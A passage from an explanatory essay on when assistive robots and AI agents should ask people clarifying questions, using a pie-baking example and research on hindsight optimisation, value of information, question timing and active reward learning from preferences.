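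One fault came from the program's list of targets. When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the program kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

In the third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes, and the robot had to avoid whichever box the person was working on. With hindsight optimisation, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's, and people spent 0.46 seconds waiting for it, compared with 1.62 seconds when it followed a fixed order. But the job took 65.9 seconds, about seven seconds longer than with the fixed order, because the robot kept adjusting its movements. People didn't rate any method higher than the others, but they gave lower ratings after the robot got too close.

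### Why this method never asks

Suppose the crust is ready at five, calling Alice loses 1 point, and each minute of delay loses 0.02. Hindsight optimisation scores the robot's options like this:

- Filling the crust with apples scores 7.
- Calling Alice scores 10 − 1 = 9.
- Waiting a minute scores 10 − 0.02 = 9.98, because the calculation assumes that the robot will know the filling a minute from now.

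So the robot waits. At 5:01 the comparison gives the same result, and it waits again. Hindsight optimisation scores every move as if the robot will know the answer before its next choice, so asking a question can only add a penalty.

Javdani and colleagues accepted this because the person steers continuously with a joystick, so the program learns about the goal without asking. A program that sought information would move the arm to wherever the person's next push would reveal most about the goal, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating to be treated as an oracle. The pie robot gets no such evidence from Alice while she is at the office. It could use hindsight optimisation to decide on the crust, but it needs another method to decide when to call.

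It is sometimes exactly right to assume that one move by the person will reveal the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved that this can happen if every goal has a move that signals it alone and signalling loses nothing. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, and the person's first block tells the robot nothing because it is the same for both shapes. A robot that learns by watching has this problem whenever the person takes a step that all the possible goals share. If Alice made the crust herself, the robot would know no more about the filling.

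The robot then puts a block on top, which suits both shapes. The shorter shape now needs two blocks at the side, and the taller one needs one at the side and one more on top. Suppose the person wants the shorter shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people think only about the task can't be sure which shape they want, because both shapes need a block there. If it started out more than two-thirds sure that the person wanted the taller shape, it will finish that one whatever the person does. A robot that expects people to choose moves that show what they want will infer that someone who wanted the taller shape would have put the block on top, and will finish the shorter one. The evidence for this is mathematical, so it doesn't show whether people would actually signal this way.

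### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

People's main complaint about hindsight optimisation was the loss of control. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tried a stricter rule, in which a copilot program overrides the human pilot only if its action is better than the pilot's under every possible goal. The rule doesn't require probabilities for the goals. Unlike a robust action, the copilot's action doesn't have to be the best one under each goal.

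The rule was tested on Lunar Lander, a game in which a player lands a rocket between two flags that can appear in any of nine places. A rocket tipping over needs to be righted wherever the flags are, so the copilot can step in without knowing where the player is heading. Eight people played with no copilot, with a standard copilot that adjusted every action, and with a copilot that followed the new rule.

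| | No copilot | Standard copilot | Override only if better for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The players felt they influenced the rocket about as much under this rule as when they flew alone. There were only eight players, and the copilot judged the actions using an expert program trained in a simulator. A household robot may not have such a program. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that much of the useful help in this game didn't depend on the goal.

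*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) contains a proof that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, but the proof doesn't apply to steps shared by every goal. It assumes that extra help improves things more under the true goal than it does on average across all the goals, whereas help with a shared step improves things equally under every goal. An assistant that holds back whenever it is unsure will therefore hold back on the crust for no reason.

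Agents built on language models can run a rough version of the same check. In a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, the agent generates several readings of what the user wants and predicts its next action under each. It then measures how far the predictions disagree:

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

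H is entropy, as before. If every reading makes the crust the next action, the disagreement is 0. If the readings split evenly among three fillings, and each reading makes the next action certain, the disagreement is 1.58 bits. The agent asks the user when the disagreement is above a threshold. If the readings agree but the agent is still unsure what to do, it uses its tools to look for the missing facts. Otherwise, it acts.

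Using a small language model, the method completed 28.17% of tasks on a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. That success rate is still low, but it is 4.57 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, and the method took fewer steps. Li and colleagues also examined 19,022 steps from such tasks and found that 89.1% of the cases concerned facts about the world, while only 10.9% concerned what the user wanted.

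Like information gain, this measure ignores the stakes, so it could lead the assistant to ask which of two equally good bowls to use. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends clarification particularly when plausible readings would lead to substantially different commitments or actions.

### Where robust steps run out

Whether a step is safe depends on which goals are on the assistant's list of candidates. If Alice wants a chicken pie, which needs another kind of crust, the robot's sweet crust is useless. Had chicken pie been on the robot's list, the crust's largest regret would have included the time needed to make a second one. Without it, the table gives the largest regret as 0.1, and the calculation doesn't show that a goal is missing. But each goal added to the list can rule out a step that suited all the others. Under McMahan and colleagues' rule,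 a single far-fetched goal is enough to stop the copilot from helping.

Shared steps can also use up things that a later step needs. Suppose the crust takes the last of the butter, and the best cherry pie has a buttery crumble on top. Making the crust first might then be a mistake if Alice wants cherry pie, and the robot will notice only if its model of the kitchen tracks the butter. Alice might also have been saving the butter for breakfast, which a reward function that scores only pies won't account for.

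Sometimes the plans for a person's possible goals share no steps. If Alice asks for "something nice for dinner" and might want a pie, a curry or a salad, the best plans for the three dishes may have nothing in common. Averaging over the goals doesn't help much. When a person might equally well want a cup on the far left or a block on the far right, the two pulls on Javdani and colleagues' robot arm cancel out, and it stays in the middle until the person moves the joystick. The kitchen robot can still do things that are easy to undo, such as getting out a saucepan, since the regret is small even if Alice wants the salad. Beyond that, it has to ask her, wait for a hint or take a chance on the most likely dish.

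## When is it better to leave a question for later?

Even when the robot can't avoid asking Alice, it can often choose when to ask. Suppose it is four o'clock and dinner is at six. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie take another. Alice gets home at five. Calling her at the office would lose 2 points because she is in a meeting, but asking her in the kitchen would lose only 0.5. Each hour that dinner is late loses 1 point. As before, the right pie scores 10, a wrong one scores 4, and the robot gives apple a probability of 0.5, so guessing loses 3 points on average.

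| Plan | Dinner at | Lost to a wrong guess | Lost to the question | Lost to lateness | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess apple | Six | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Call the office at four | Six | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait until five, ask, then start | Seven | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Make the crust, then ask at five | Six | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

The robot does best if it waits until five to ask Alice and spends the hour on work that her answer wouldn't change. Waiting without working is only slightly better than calling her right away, because the robot loses 1.5 fewer points on the question but loses 1 point for the late dinner.

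### What deferring costs

To compare asking now with asking later in general, measure both against a robot that knows the answer from the start. Asking now costs c, the price of the question. Deferring costs

q[(1 − u)c′ + uV] + d

Here q is the probability that the question will still matter when the robot gets to it. If it does, then with probability u the robot can't reach the person and has to guess, which loses V. Otherwise it asks then, which loses c′. The last term, d, is the expected loss from delay and from work that an earlier answer would have changed. Deferring is better than asking now when the total is less than c, the loss from asking now.

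For the plan that starts with the crust, q is 1, and u and d are 0, so deferring costs 0.5, compared with 2 for the call. If there is a chance u that Alice will instead go straight out with her phone off, deferring costs 0.5 + 2.5u, which is less than the cost of the call as long as u is below 0.6.

Suppose that on another evening the fruit is coming by delivery, and the shop is often out of stock. There is a 30% chance (q = 0.3) that all three kinds will arrive. Otherwise only one will, and the robot will have nothing to ask. Alice is out, so a call carries a loss of 2 whenever the robot makes it, and there is a 50% chance that she won't pick up later. Starting without her answer loses 0.5 on average. The expected loss from deferring is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) + 0.5 = 1.25, so the robot should wait for the delivery. If the shop always has all three kinds, q is 1 and the expected loss from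 deferring is 3, so the robot should call now. The two options are equal when q is 0.6.

The robot could also never call, and guess if all three kinds arrive. At q = 0.3 the guess itself loses 0.9 on average. If d comes entirely from work that her answer would have changed, the robot loses that too, and the total is 1.4, slightly worse than deferring. But if d comes from holding up dinner to wait for her answer, the robot avoids it by guessing, and guessing loses the least of the three options.

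If asking later is no more of a burden than asking now, the person will certainly be available and waiting does no damage, the formula reduces to qc. This is never more than c, and it is less whenever the question might go away, for instance because Alice might walk in with a bag of cherries. In a long task, though, d tends to grow as the assistant does more work based on a wrong assumption, and researchers have measured how quickly an answer loses its value to AI agents.

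### Questions that may never matter

Some questions have such a small q that an assistant should probably never ask them. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah imagines a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before it starts work. It asks what time she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable, but later it asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars.

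People don't ask about Martians, because they don't expect the answer to affect what they do. The learning module of a two-phase robot can't judge this because it doesn't consider the robot's plans. Shah calls choosing questions in light of those plans *relevance-aware active learning*, where "active learning" means that the learner picks its own questions. A robot that does this can put off questions about Martians until it hears that they are likely to land soon.

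A low probability isn't enough reason to defer a question, because u and V matter too. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a house fire, the robot would have no time to ask questions during it, and rescuing the wrong things would lose 5,000 points. Deferring the question of what to rescue then has an expected loss of 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 points, so the robot should ask now if asking loses only 2. It can defer the question of where to hide from Martians, because even if hiding in the wrong place would lose a million points, a one-in-a-billion chance of their arrival makes the expected loss only 0.001 points.

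Shah says that his paper describes mathematically optimal agents and doesn't cover how to build them. At the University of Michigan, Cohn, Durfee and Singh have done experiments on a related problem, in which an agent picks which future situation to ask about. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011) studied questions of the form "What would you do here?", where "here" could be a place the agent might never reach. It compared two ways of choosing the place. One used the value of information, calculated from the agent's current location. The other, by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, picked the place where the agent was most uncertain about the best action, whether or not it was likely to go there.

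Their first test was Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares with two sources of reward or penalty in unknown positions. There were 2,500 possible reward functions, and a program that knew the true one answered up to five questions. The researchers varied how much future rewards counted. When a reward lost four-fifths of its value with each step of delay, only the squares near the start mattered much. The value-of-information method then did clearly better than the uncertainty-based method, which did about as well as asking at random. When a reward lost only a tenth of its value per step, the value-of-information method was still ahead from the second question to the fourth.

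Calculating the value of a question takes much longer, however, because the agent has to work out a new plan for every possible answer. In a second test, a simulated driver had to learn how much its operator minded collisions, tailgating and following other cars, with 1,000 possible combinations. The uncertainty method could assess a question about 200 times as fast. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose, this method found better questions because it could assess many more of them. A hybrid did at least as well as either method at every time limit. It used uncertainty to rank 16 random questions, then calculated the value of as many as it could, starting from the top. The driver asked all its questions before getting on the road, so this test compared ways to choose questions but didn't examine when to ask them.

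### Starting from the decision

Another way to save time is to start with the choice the agent is stuck on. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, calls this asking on a "wish-to-know" basis. For example, an estate agent may have time to show a client only one of two neighbourhoods. The estate agent wishes to know which neighbourhood has the home the client would like best, but the client hasn't seen any of the homes. The estate agent can instead ask whether the client has children, because one neighbourhood has better schools.

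The program first works out the ideal question, the one whose answer would be most useful, ignoring whether the person could answer it. Cohn proved that if a question can have only k possible answers, the program can restrict this search to questions that ask which of k courses of action the person prefers. From the questions it can actually ask, the program then picks the one whose answer would leave it least uncertain about the answer to the ideal question. Making a new plan for every possible answer takes most of the computing time, and this second step doesn't require it.

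If Alice's pie is a surprise, the robot can't ask its ideal question, "Apple, blueberry or cherry?", but it can ask which jam she would like from the shop.

Cohn tested the method on data about homes in Boston. The program had to recommend one of 15 homes, and it could ask the client to compare two homes from a separate list. The questions it chose were nearly as valuable as the best ones available, as long as the list allowed a balanced range of questions, including some valuable ones.

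In these tests the program asked one question and then made its recommendation, so it had no choice about when to ask. But if the robot can identify which decision a question is for, it can also work out the latest time to ask. The jam question is for choosing the filling, so it can wait until the crust is ready.

### Asking when the next action depends on it

*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), an earlier paper by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues from the same group, turns that deadline into a rule. The agent finds its most valuable question, then works out the best plan for each possible answer. If all of these plans start with the same action, the agent takes that action and checks again. If they don't, it asks. This rule, called "Ask When Impacts Next Action", would have the pie robot make the crust and then ask about the filling.

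Their simplest example is a path that branches twice. The agent doesn't know how likely each move is to take it left or right. If it asks at the start, its best question is about the right-hand branch, which leads to the largest reward. But the answer can't change its first move, and half the time it will end up on the left, where the answer is useless. If it moves first, it can ask about the branch it has reached.

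They also tried the rule on a grid of nine squares. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, which was worth 1 point, while avoiding squares worth −10 and −2. It could ask only one question. In one version it didn't know where its moves were likely to take it, and in the other it didn't know what the squares were worth. The table shows how much the question added to the agent's average reward.

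| What the agent didn't know | Asked at the start | Asked when the next action depended on it | Asked at a random time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its moves would take it | 0.715 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
| What the squares were worth | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

When the agent was unsure about its moves, following the rule made the question about a fifth more valuable. Even tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to ask was better than asking at the start, because by the time it asked, the agent could see which bad squares it had wandered towards. When it didn't know what the squares were worth, it gained nothing by waiting, because it needed that information to choose a direction.

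Better timing may not explain all of the improvement from 0.715 to 0.869. Cohn notes that, in this set-up, the agent learned from its own moves until it asked and received no further information afterwards. An agent that asked later therefore had more chances to learn for itself. That is a legitimate reason for a real assistant to wait, but it is different from waiting in order to ask about the right place.

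The rule is also based only on the next action, not on whether the person will be available later or how burdensome the question will be by then. A robot following it would finish the crust while Alice boarded her flight. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot decides during the task when to show a person a question, based on the question's expected value. It needed fewer questions than the comparison methods.

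### Working while the answer is on its way

When replies are slow, the robot can text Alice first and make the crust while it waits. If it stood idle instead, the delay could make asking worse than guessing, even if the text didn't bother her.

This happened in a simulation by Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012). The agent had to build a machine from three components, and there were three types of each component to choose from. Each component took two steps, one to select it and one to assign its type, and the agent couldn't change the type afterwards. Every step before the machine was finished lost 0.2 points. The agent knew ten possible sets of preferences that the user might have, and it could ask one question, which was free but took two steps to answer. Over 180 trials, the strategies ranked as follows,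 from best to worst:

1. Choose the question and the work to do in the meantime together.
2. Keep to the plan the agent would have followed without asking, and choose the question that best fits that plan.
3. Never ask.
4. Ask, then wait for the answer before doing anything else.

An agent that asked and then waited did worse than one that never asked, because it lost more by idling for two steps than it gained from the answer. The best strategy was usually to ask about the component the agent was least sure of and assign the ones it was surer of while waiting. The agent that kept to its original plan assigned the components in a fixed order. It sometimes had to pass up the most useful question because it would have assigned the component in question before the answer arrived.

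The penalties in this simulation were fairly high, and a smaller penalty for each step could change the order of the last two strategies. But the most useful question and the best next action depended on each other, so a program that chooses them separately can miss the best combination.

### Where looking one step ahead goes wrong

Many systems decide whether to ask by comparing the value of an answer with the penalty for asking, as if they would have no later chance to learn anything. At four o'clock, an answer from Alice adds 3 points and calling her subtracts 2. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore calls her and scores 8, when it could have scored 9.5 by making the crust first. Calling is better than never asking, but the robot should have compared it with asking at five. Hindsight optimisation makes the opposite mistake and never asks.

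In the branching-path example, Cohn and colleagues measured how much a one-step calculation can overestimate a question's value. The calculation put the value of the agent's best question at 0.0212. When they gave the agent one randomly chosen piece of extra information after its question, the question added only 0.0164. With two extra pieces, it added 0.0121. If asking carried a penalty of 0.018, the agent would ask in both cases and end up worse off. The agent did not expect the extra information, but an assistant that knows more evidence is coming will make the same mistake if it leaves that evidence out of its calculation.

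A one-step calculation also misses questions that are valuable only in combination, like the texts to Alice's two brothers, and the chance to ask them may pass. Suppose Alice has two guests coming and the robot is making an apple pie. She would score a pie with a plain crust at 7, and one with an almond crust at 11 if both guests can eat almonds but 0 if either can't. Each guest has an independent 0.6 probability of being able to eat almonds, and each question to a guest lowers the score by 0.5.

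If the robot asks one guest and hears "yes", the almond crust has an expected score of 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, so it should still make the plain one. It should also make the plain one if it hears "no". Since neither answer alone would change its choice, a robot that looks only one step ahead will start on the plain crust without asking. But there is a 36% chance that both guests can eat almonds, and finding that out would gain 4 points, or 1.44 on average. The robot needs to ask the second guest only if the first says "yes", so it would lose an average of 0.8 points for asking questions, leaving a net gain of 0.64. It has to ask before making the crust, because the answers are useless afterwards. It could also put both questions in one message, although grouping questions has drawbacks.

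This weakness did little harm in Cohn and colleagues' small worlds. They let the agent ask two questions, choosing each by a one-step calculation. They compared the result with the best fixed pair of questions, which they picked after seeing how every pair turned out. The one-step agent did slightly better in two of four tests and slightly worse in the other two. It couldn't choose its first question with the second in mind, but it could choose the second after hearing the first answer, which a fixed pair doesn't allow. They couldn't compare the agent with the best possible two-question plan because finding that plan would have taken too much computation.

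Longer sequences of questions gave mixed results. In Puddle World, when rewards lost 1% of their value per step, the value-of-information method chose the best first question, but the uncertainty method was ahead by the fourth. Choosing the best single question each time had not produced the best set of five. When rewards lost 0.1% per step, the value-of-information method was ahead again. At that rate, almost all of the reward came from where the agent finally settled, which was what its questions were about.

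## What is gained and lost by asking everything at the start?

The simulated driver in Cohn, Durfee and Singh's test asked all its questions before it started driving. Most research on learning rewards from people's answers follows the same order. In *active reward learning*, a program asks the questions that should teach it most about a person's reward function, stops asking, and then works out how to behave.

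### How the questioning usually runs

People find it hard to put a number on a robot's behaviour, so the program usually shows them two short runs of behaviour, called *trajectories*, and asks which they prefer. It describes each trajectory by a few *features*, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the program has to learn the weights. It goes through these steps:

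1. Start with a belief about the weights.
2. Search for the pair of trajectories whose comparison would be most informative.
3. Show the person that pair and update the belief by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it is time to stop.
5. Find the behaviour with the highest expected reward under the final belief, and carry it out.

Suppose Alice's robot doesn't know whether she cares about speed or tidiness when it cooks, and thinks the two equally likely. It shows her a fast, messy run, with 2 for speed and 0 for tidiness, and a slow, tidy run with the opposite scores. The usual user model is

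P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

where w stands for the weights and φ for the features. If Alice gives speed a weight of 1 and tidiness 0, she picks the fast run with probability 0.88. If her weights are the other way round, she picks it with probability 0.12. So if she picks the fast run, the robot's belief that she cares about speed rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to learn how people want a car to drive. Its program built its own pairs of trajectories and looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In a driving simulator, the program learned faster than programs that didn't choose their questions or didn't build their own trajectories.

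Volume removal has an odd flaw, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, identified. Two identical trajectories get the highest possible score, because the program can't predict which one the person will pick. Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which they write as

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

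The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be when giving it. For two identical runs, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. For the fast and tidy runs, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The second term also makes the robot more likely to choose questions that people find easier to answer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used neural networks instead of hand-picked features to predict the reward. People compared clips one or two seconds long. The program usually had three reward predictors, and it asked about the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most. This method of choosing questions was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

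In that system, the questions continued throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues asked them all at the beginning, the results were poor. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The early clips came from a program that could barely play, and they didn't cover what it would do later. The program asked questions only during training, not while it played, but a robot that asks all its questions before starting a job runs a similar risk, because it can ask only about situations it foresees.

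Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so learning a detailed reward function from comparisons can take hundreds of answers. In simulations reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a program needed 958 random questions before its errors in predicting preferences fell to 10%. Choosing questions by information gain reduced that to 563, and the best method needed 413.

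Current research tries to make better use of the first few answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, in which people tend to attend to some features and neglect others. The program keeps what it learned about the features people attended to and starts afresh on the neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant to the task hardly matter to the person. In simulations with few questions, the program did up to 30.8% better than the standard method.

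### When the program stops

Many programs stop asking after a fixed number of questions. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which scales information gain up to neural networks, takes that number as an input. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when every question's penalty exceeds its gain.

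In the cooking example, the first comparison is expected to give the robot 0.47 bits of information. After Alice answers, showing her the same pair again is expected to give only 0.21. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3 bits and the robot has no better pair to show, it asks once and stops. In four simulated tasks, this stopping rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest.

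Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that it is optimal to stop asking when no single question gains enough information to justify asking it. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a list of questions can't be expected to gain more information than the sum of what each would gain alone. If no single question is justified, no list is either. The value of information doesn't work this way, since the texts to Alice's two brothers were worth something together but nothing separately.

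The proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, cherry, chicken or leek pie. Asking "Sweet or savoury?" gains 1 bit of information. "Apple or cherry?" gains only 0.5, because Alice would answer at random if she wanted a savoury pie, and "Chicken or leek?" gains 0.5 for the same reason. If the first question carries a penalty of 1.1 bits and the others 0.6 each, each penalty exceeds the gain, so the robot stops. But if it asked the first question and then whichever of the others fitted the reply, it would gain 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.7.

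A more serious difficulty is that the rule requires the burden of asking a question to be measured in bits. Alice's annoyance at a phone call takes points off her evening, and there is no fixed way to convert points into bits. If the burden were set at 1 bit, the robot would still ask about the pattern on the crust, which hardly matters to her.

### Asking only what separates the best plans

An initial round of questions can focus more closely on the task. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone in a small grid with walls. The robot can take only four steps, and the grid contains an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. It hasn't been told how much the person likes each food, but more food is always better. A program designed to learn the whole reward function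 accurately would ask about all four.

But only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of those two foods can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

Information Directed Reward Learning, or IDRL, finds such questions in three steps. It first draws several reward functions at random from its belief and works out a good policy for each, which gives it a set of policies that might be best. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. Finally, it asks the question that should reveal most about that difference:

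q* = argmax_q I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, G is the total reward of each, and I is information gain.

Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows how far the robots' reward fell short of the best possible after 20 questions.

| How the program chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
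|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, with policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, with policies updated after each question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the corridor task, choosing questions for information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because many of the questions were about parts of the corridor that didn't matter yet. IDRL asked first about clips near the starting point, then about clips further along as the robot learned to travel further. The robot behaved much better as a result, though the learned reward function was not always more accurate overall. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three. Across a broader set of eight simulated tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few.

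The same idea is used outside robotics. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a program that asks clinicians to compare patients' outcomes and chooses the comparisons that reveal most about a treatment's effect.

IDRL therefore deals with most of the questions about Martians, but it still finishes asking before it returns a policy for the robot to carry out. Suppose the two routes share their first two steps, and someone takes the corn while the robot is on its way. A robot that waited until the routes split would have nothing to ask, but IDRL would already have asked both questions. It also can't postpone a question that the person will be able to answer better in an hour.

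Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations before asking questions, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, while the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. In their simulations, this order worked slightly but consistently better. The same reasoning also applies to evidence that turns up during a job, such as the fruit delivery, but a robot that asks everything at the start has to choose its questions without that evidence.

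### Answers that pay off more than once

The case for asking early is stronger when the answers will be useful for a long time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent whose score is reduced each time it asks to see the reward for what it has just done. If it doesn't ask, it still earns the reward but doesn't find out how large it was.

The simplest case is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The best plan is to pay for information for some number of rounds and then never pay again. If the agent doesn't pay in one round, it starts the next knowing no more than before and with fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a question that wasn't worth asking in the earlier round can't be worth asking in the later one.

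An early phase of questions is therefore right for some problems. In this one, unlike the pie example, the agent faces the same choice every time and can learn only by asking. In the kitchen, the robot can find new evidence without asking, and the next step may depend on an answer that the last step didn't need, so a question can become more valuable as the work goes on.

Repetition can also justify questions that aren't worth asking for a single job. Knowing the right crust pattern is worth about 0.09 points per pie. If asking loses 1 point, the robot shouldn't ask for one pie, but it should if it expects to make at least twelve and Alice's taste won't change. Krueger and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide how many times an agent should pay to see a particular reward:

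number of times = k × episodes left × value of information per episode / cost

The constant k sets how eager the agent is to ask.

Even with thousands of episodes ahead, some questions aren't worth asking. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so there is no point in asking how good that position is. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar case with a long path that splits only near the end, where only the last two squares are worth asking about. Agents that estimated the value of information did best there. On a path with no split, they asked too often and did worse overall than agents using simpler rules. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues call them preliminary.

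They also point out that an agent can sometimes explore without asking anything, learn how its environment works, and only then ask about the rewards that matter. So the best time for a block of questions may be early in a long series of tasks, but not at the very beginning.

Answers to questions chosen for one task can be less useful for another. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function that carries over to other environments. If a wall in the food grid moves next week and the pear comes within reach, the robot will have learned nothing about pears. Broader questions would have taken more of the person's time at first but might have covered the new layout. It makes sense for Alice's robot to ask early about things that rarely change, such as allergies, but her choice of filling may be different every time.

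### One interruption or several

Asking everything at the start also means interrupting the person only once. Suppose each interruption loses 1.5 points, however short it is, and each question in it loses another 0.2. Four questions asked together lose 1.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.3 points, while four asked separately lose 4 × 1.7 = 6.8.

But the robot may not need all four answers. If each question has a 0.3 probability of mattering, asking only as needed loses 0.3 × 6.8 = 2.04 points on average, slightly less than the 2.3 lost by asking all four at the start. Asking everything first is better only when the probability is above 2.3 / 6.8, or about 0.34.

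The robot can also combine the two plans. Suppose the questions could come up one after another, and knowing whether one matters doesn't help the robot predict whether the others will. The robot waits until one matters, then asks it together with all those that might still come up.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ask all four at the start | 2.30 |
| Ask each question only if it matters | 2.04 |
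| Wait until one matters, then ask it and the rest together | 1.59 |

The third plan does best because there is a 24% chance that none of the questions will matter, and otherwise the robot interrupts Alice only once.

Asking everything at the start can become the better choice when the robot can reuse the answers. If it makes two pies and the answers stay true, each question has a 51% chance of mattering at least once. Asking as needed then loses an average of 3.47 points over the two pies, while asking all four questions at the start still loses 2.3.

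A robot that asks questions in groups can't use the first answer to choose the second question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) tested a program that asked questions in groups of ten. In a simple simulation, it needed more questions than a program that chose them one at a time. But in five other simulated tasks, it took only about 4 to 6 seconds to produce each question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time, so a person waiting at a screen might well prefer to answer a few more.

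These calculations also assume that an early answer is as good as a later one. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* notes that people are least sure what information would help the agent before training starts. They may also find it harder to answer questions about a situation in the abstract than when they are in it.

Asking as needed, however, requires Alice to be reachable all evening. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person on call is a burden even if no question comes. If being on call loses Alice half a point, asking each question as needed loses 2.54 in total and is no longer better than asking all four first. Waiting and then grouping loses 2.09, which is still slightly better.

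Asking every question at the start also gives the person a single plan to check before the robot acts. If the robot instead asks four questions along the way, each with three possible answers, there could be 81 versions of the plan to check.

A study by Bıyık and colleagues shows why such a check is useful. Fifteen people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a box. Each person used two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 questions to answer. When the researchers moved the box, many of the arms taught only by demonstration didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the box. Someone watching that plan in a simulator could have objected before the real arm moved. The participants preferred the method with questions and thought it did the task better, although several complained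 about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

On long computer tasks, an agent should ask about the goal before it begins, even if it saves its other questions for a single later interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value to AI agents after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway through.

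## Do people answer better in the situation than in the abstract?

A robot that asks all its questions at the start relies on Alice to give good answers before the work begins. Suppose it asks her in January what kind of pie she likes. It could instead wait until an evening in July, when she is standing in the kitchen next to a bowl of cherries, and ask "Apple, blueberry or cherry?" Her answer in July will probably be better, for several reasons. She doesn't have to imagine how hungry she will be or how good the fruit will look. She has to answer for only one evening, not for every pie the robot will make. She knows she will eat the pie in an hour or two. Anything else that affects the choice, such as who is coming to dinner, is fresh in her mind.

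Some of these advantages don't require the robot to wait. It could ask a week ahead about one particular evening, or show her pictures of the finished pies. So it helps to know which advantages make the most difference.

An answer about one evening can be worth more than a general one. Suppose Alice wants apple on 50% of evenings, blueberry on 30% and cherry on 20%. In January she truthfully says, "Usually apple." The robot already had that estimate, so her answer is worth nothing, and the robot will still bake the wrong pie half the time. An equally truthful answer about tonight is worth 3 points. In January she could give a fuller answer, such as "apple in winter and cherry in summer, unless my sister is visiting", but she would have to think of all the exceptions herself.

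### Preferences that people form while answering

The discussion so far assumes that Alice already has a preference and only needs to report it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments suggesting that people often form a preference while answering, and that the way the question is asked affects which preference they form.

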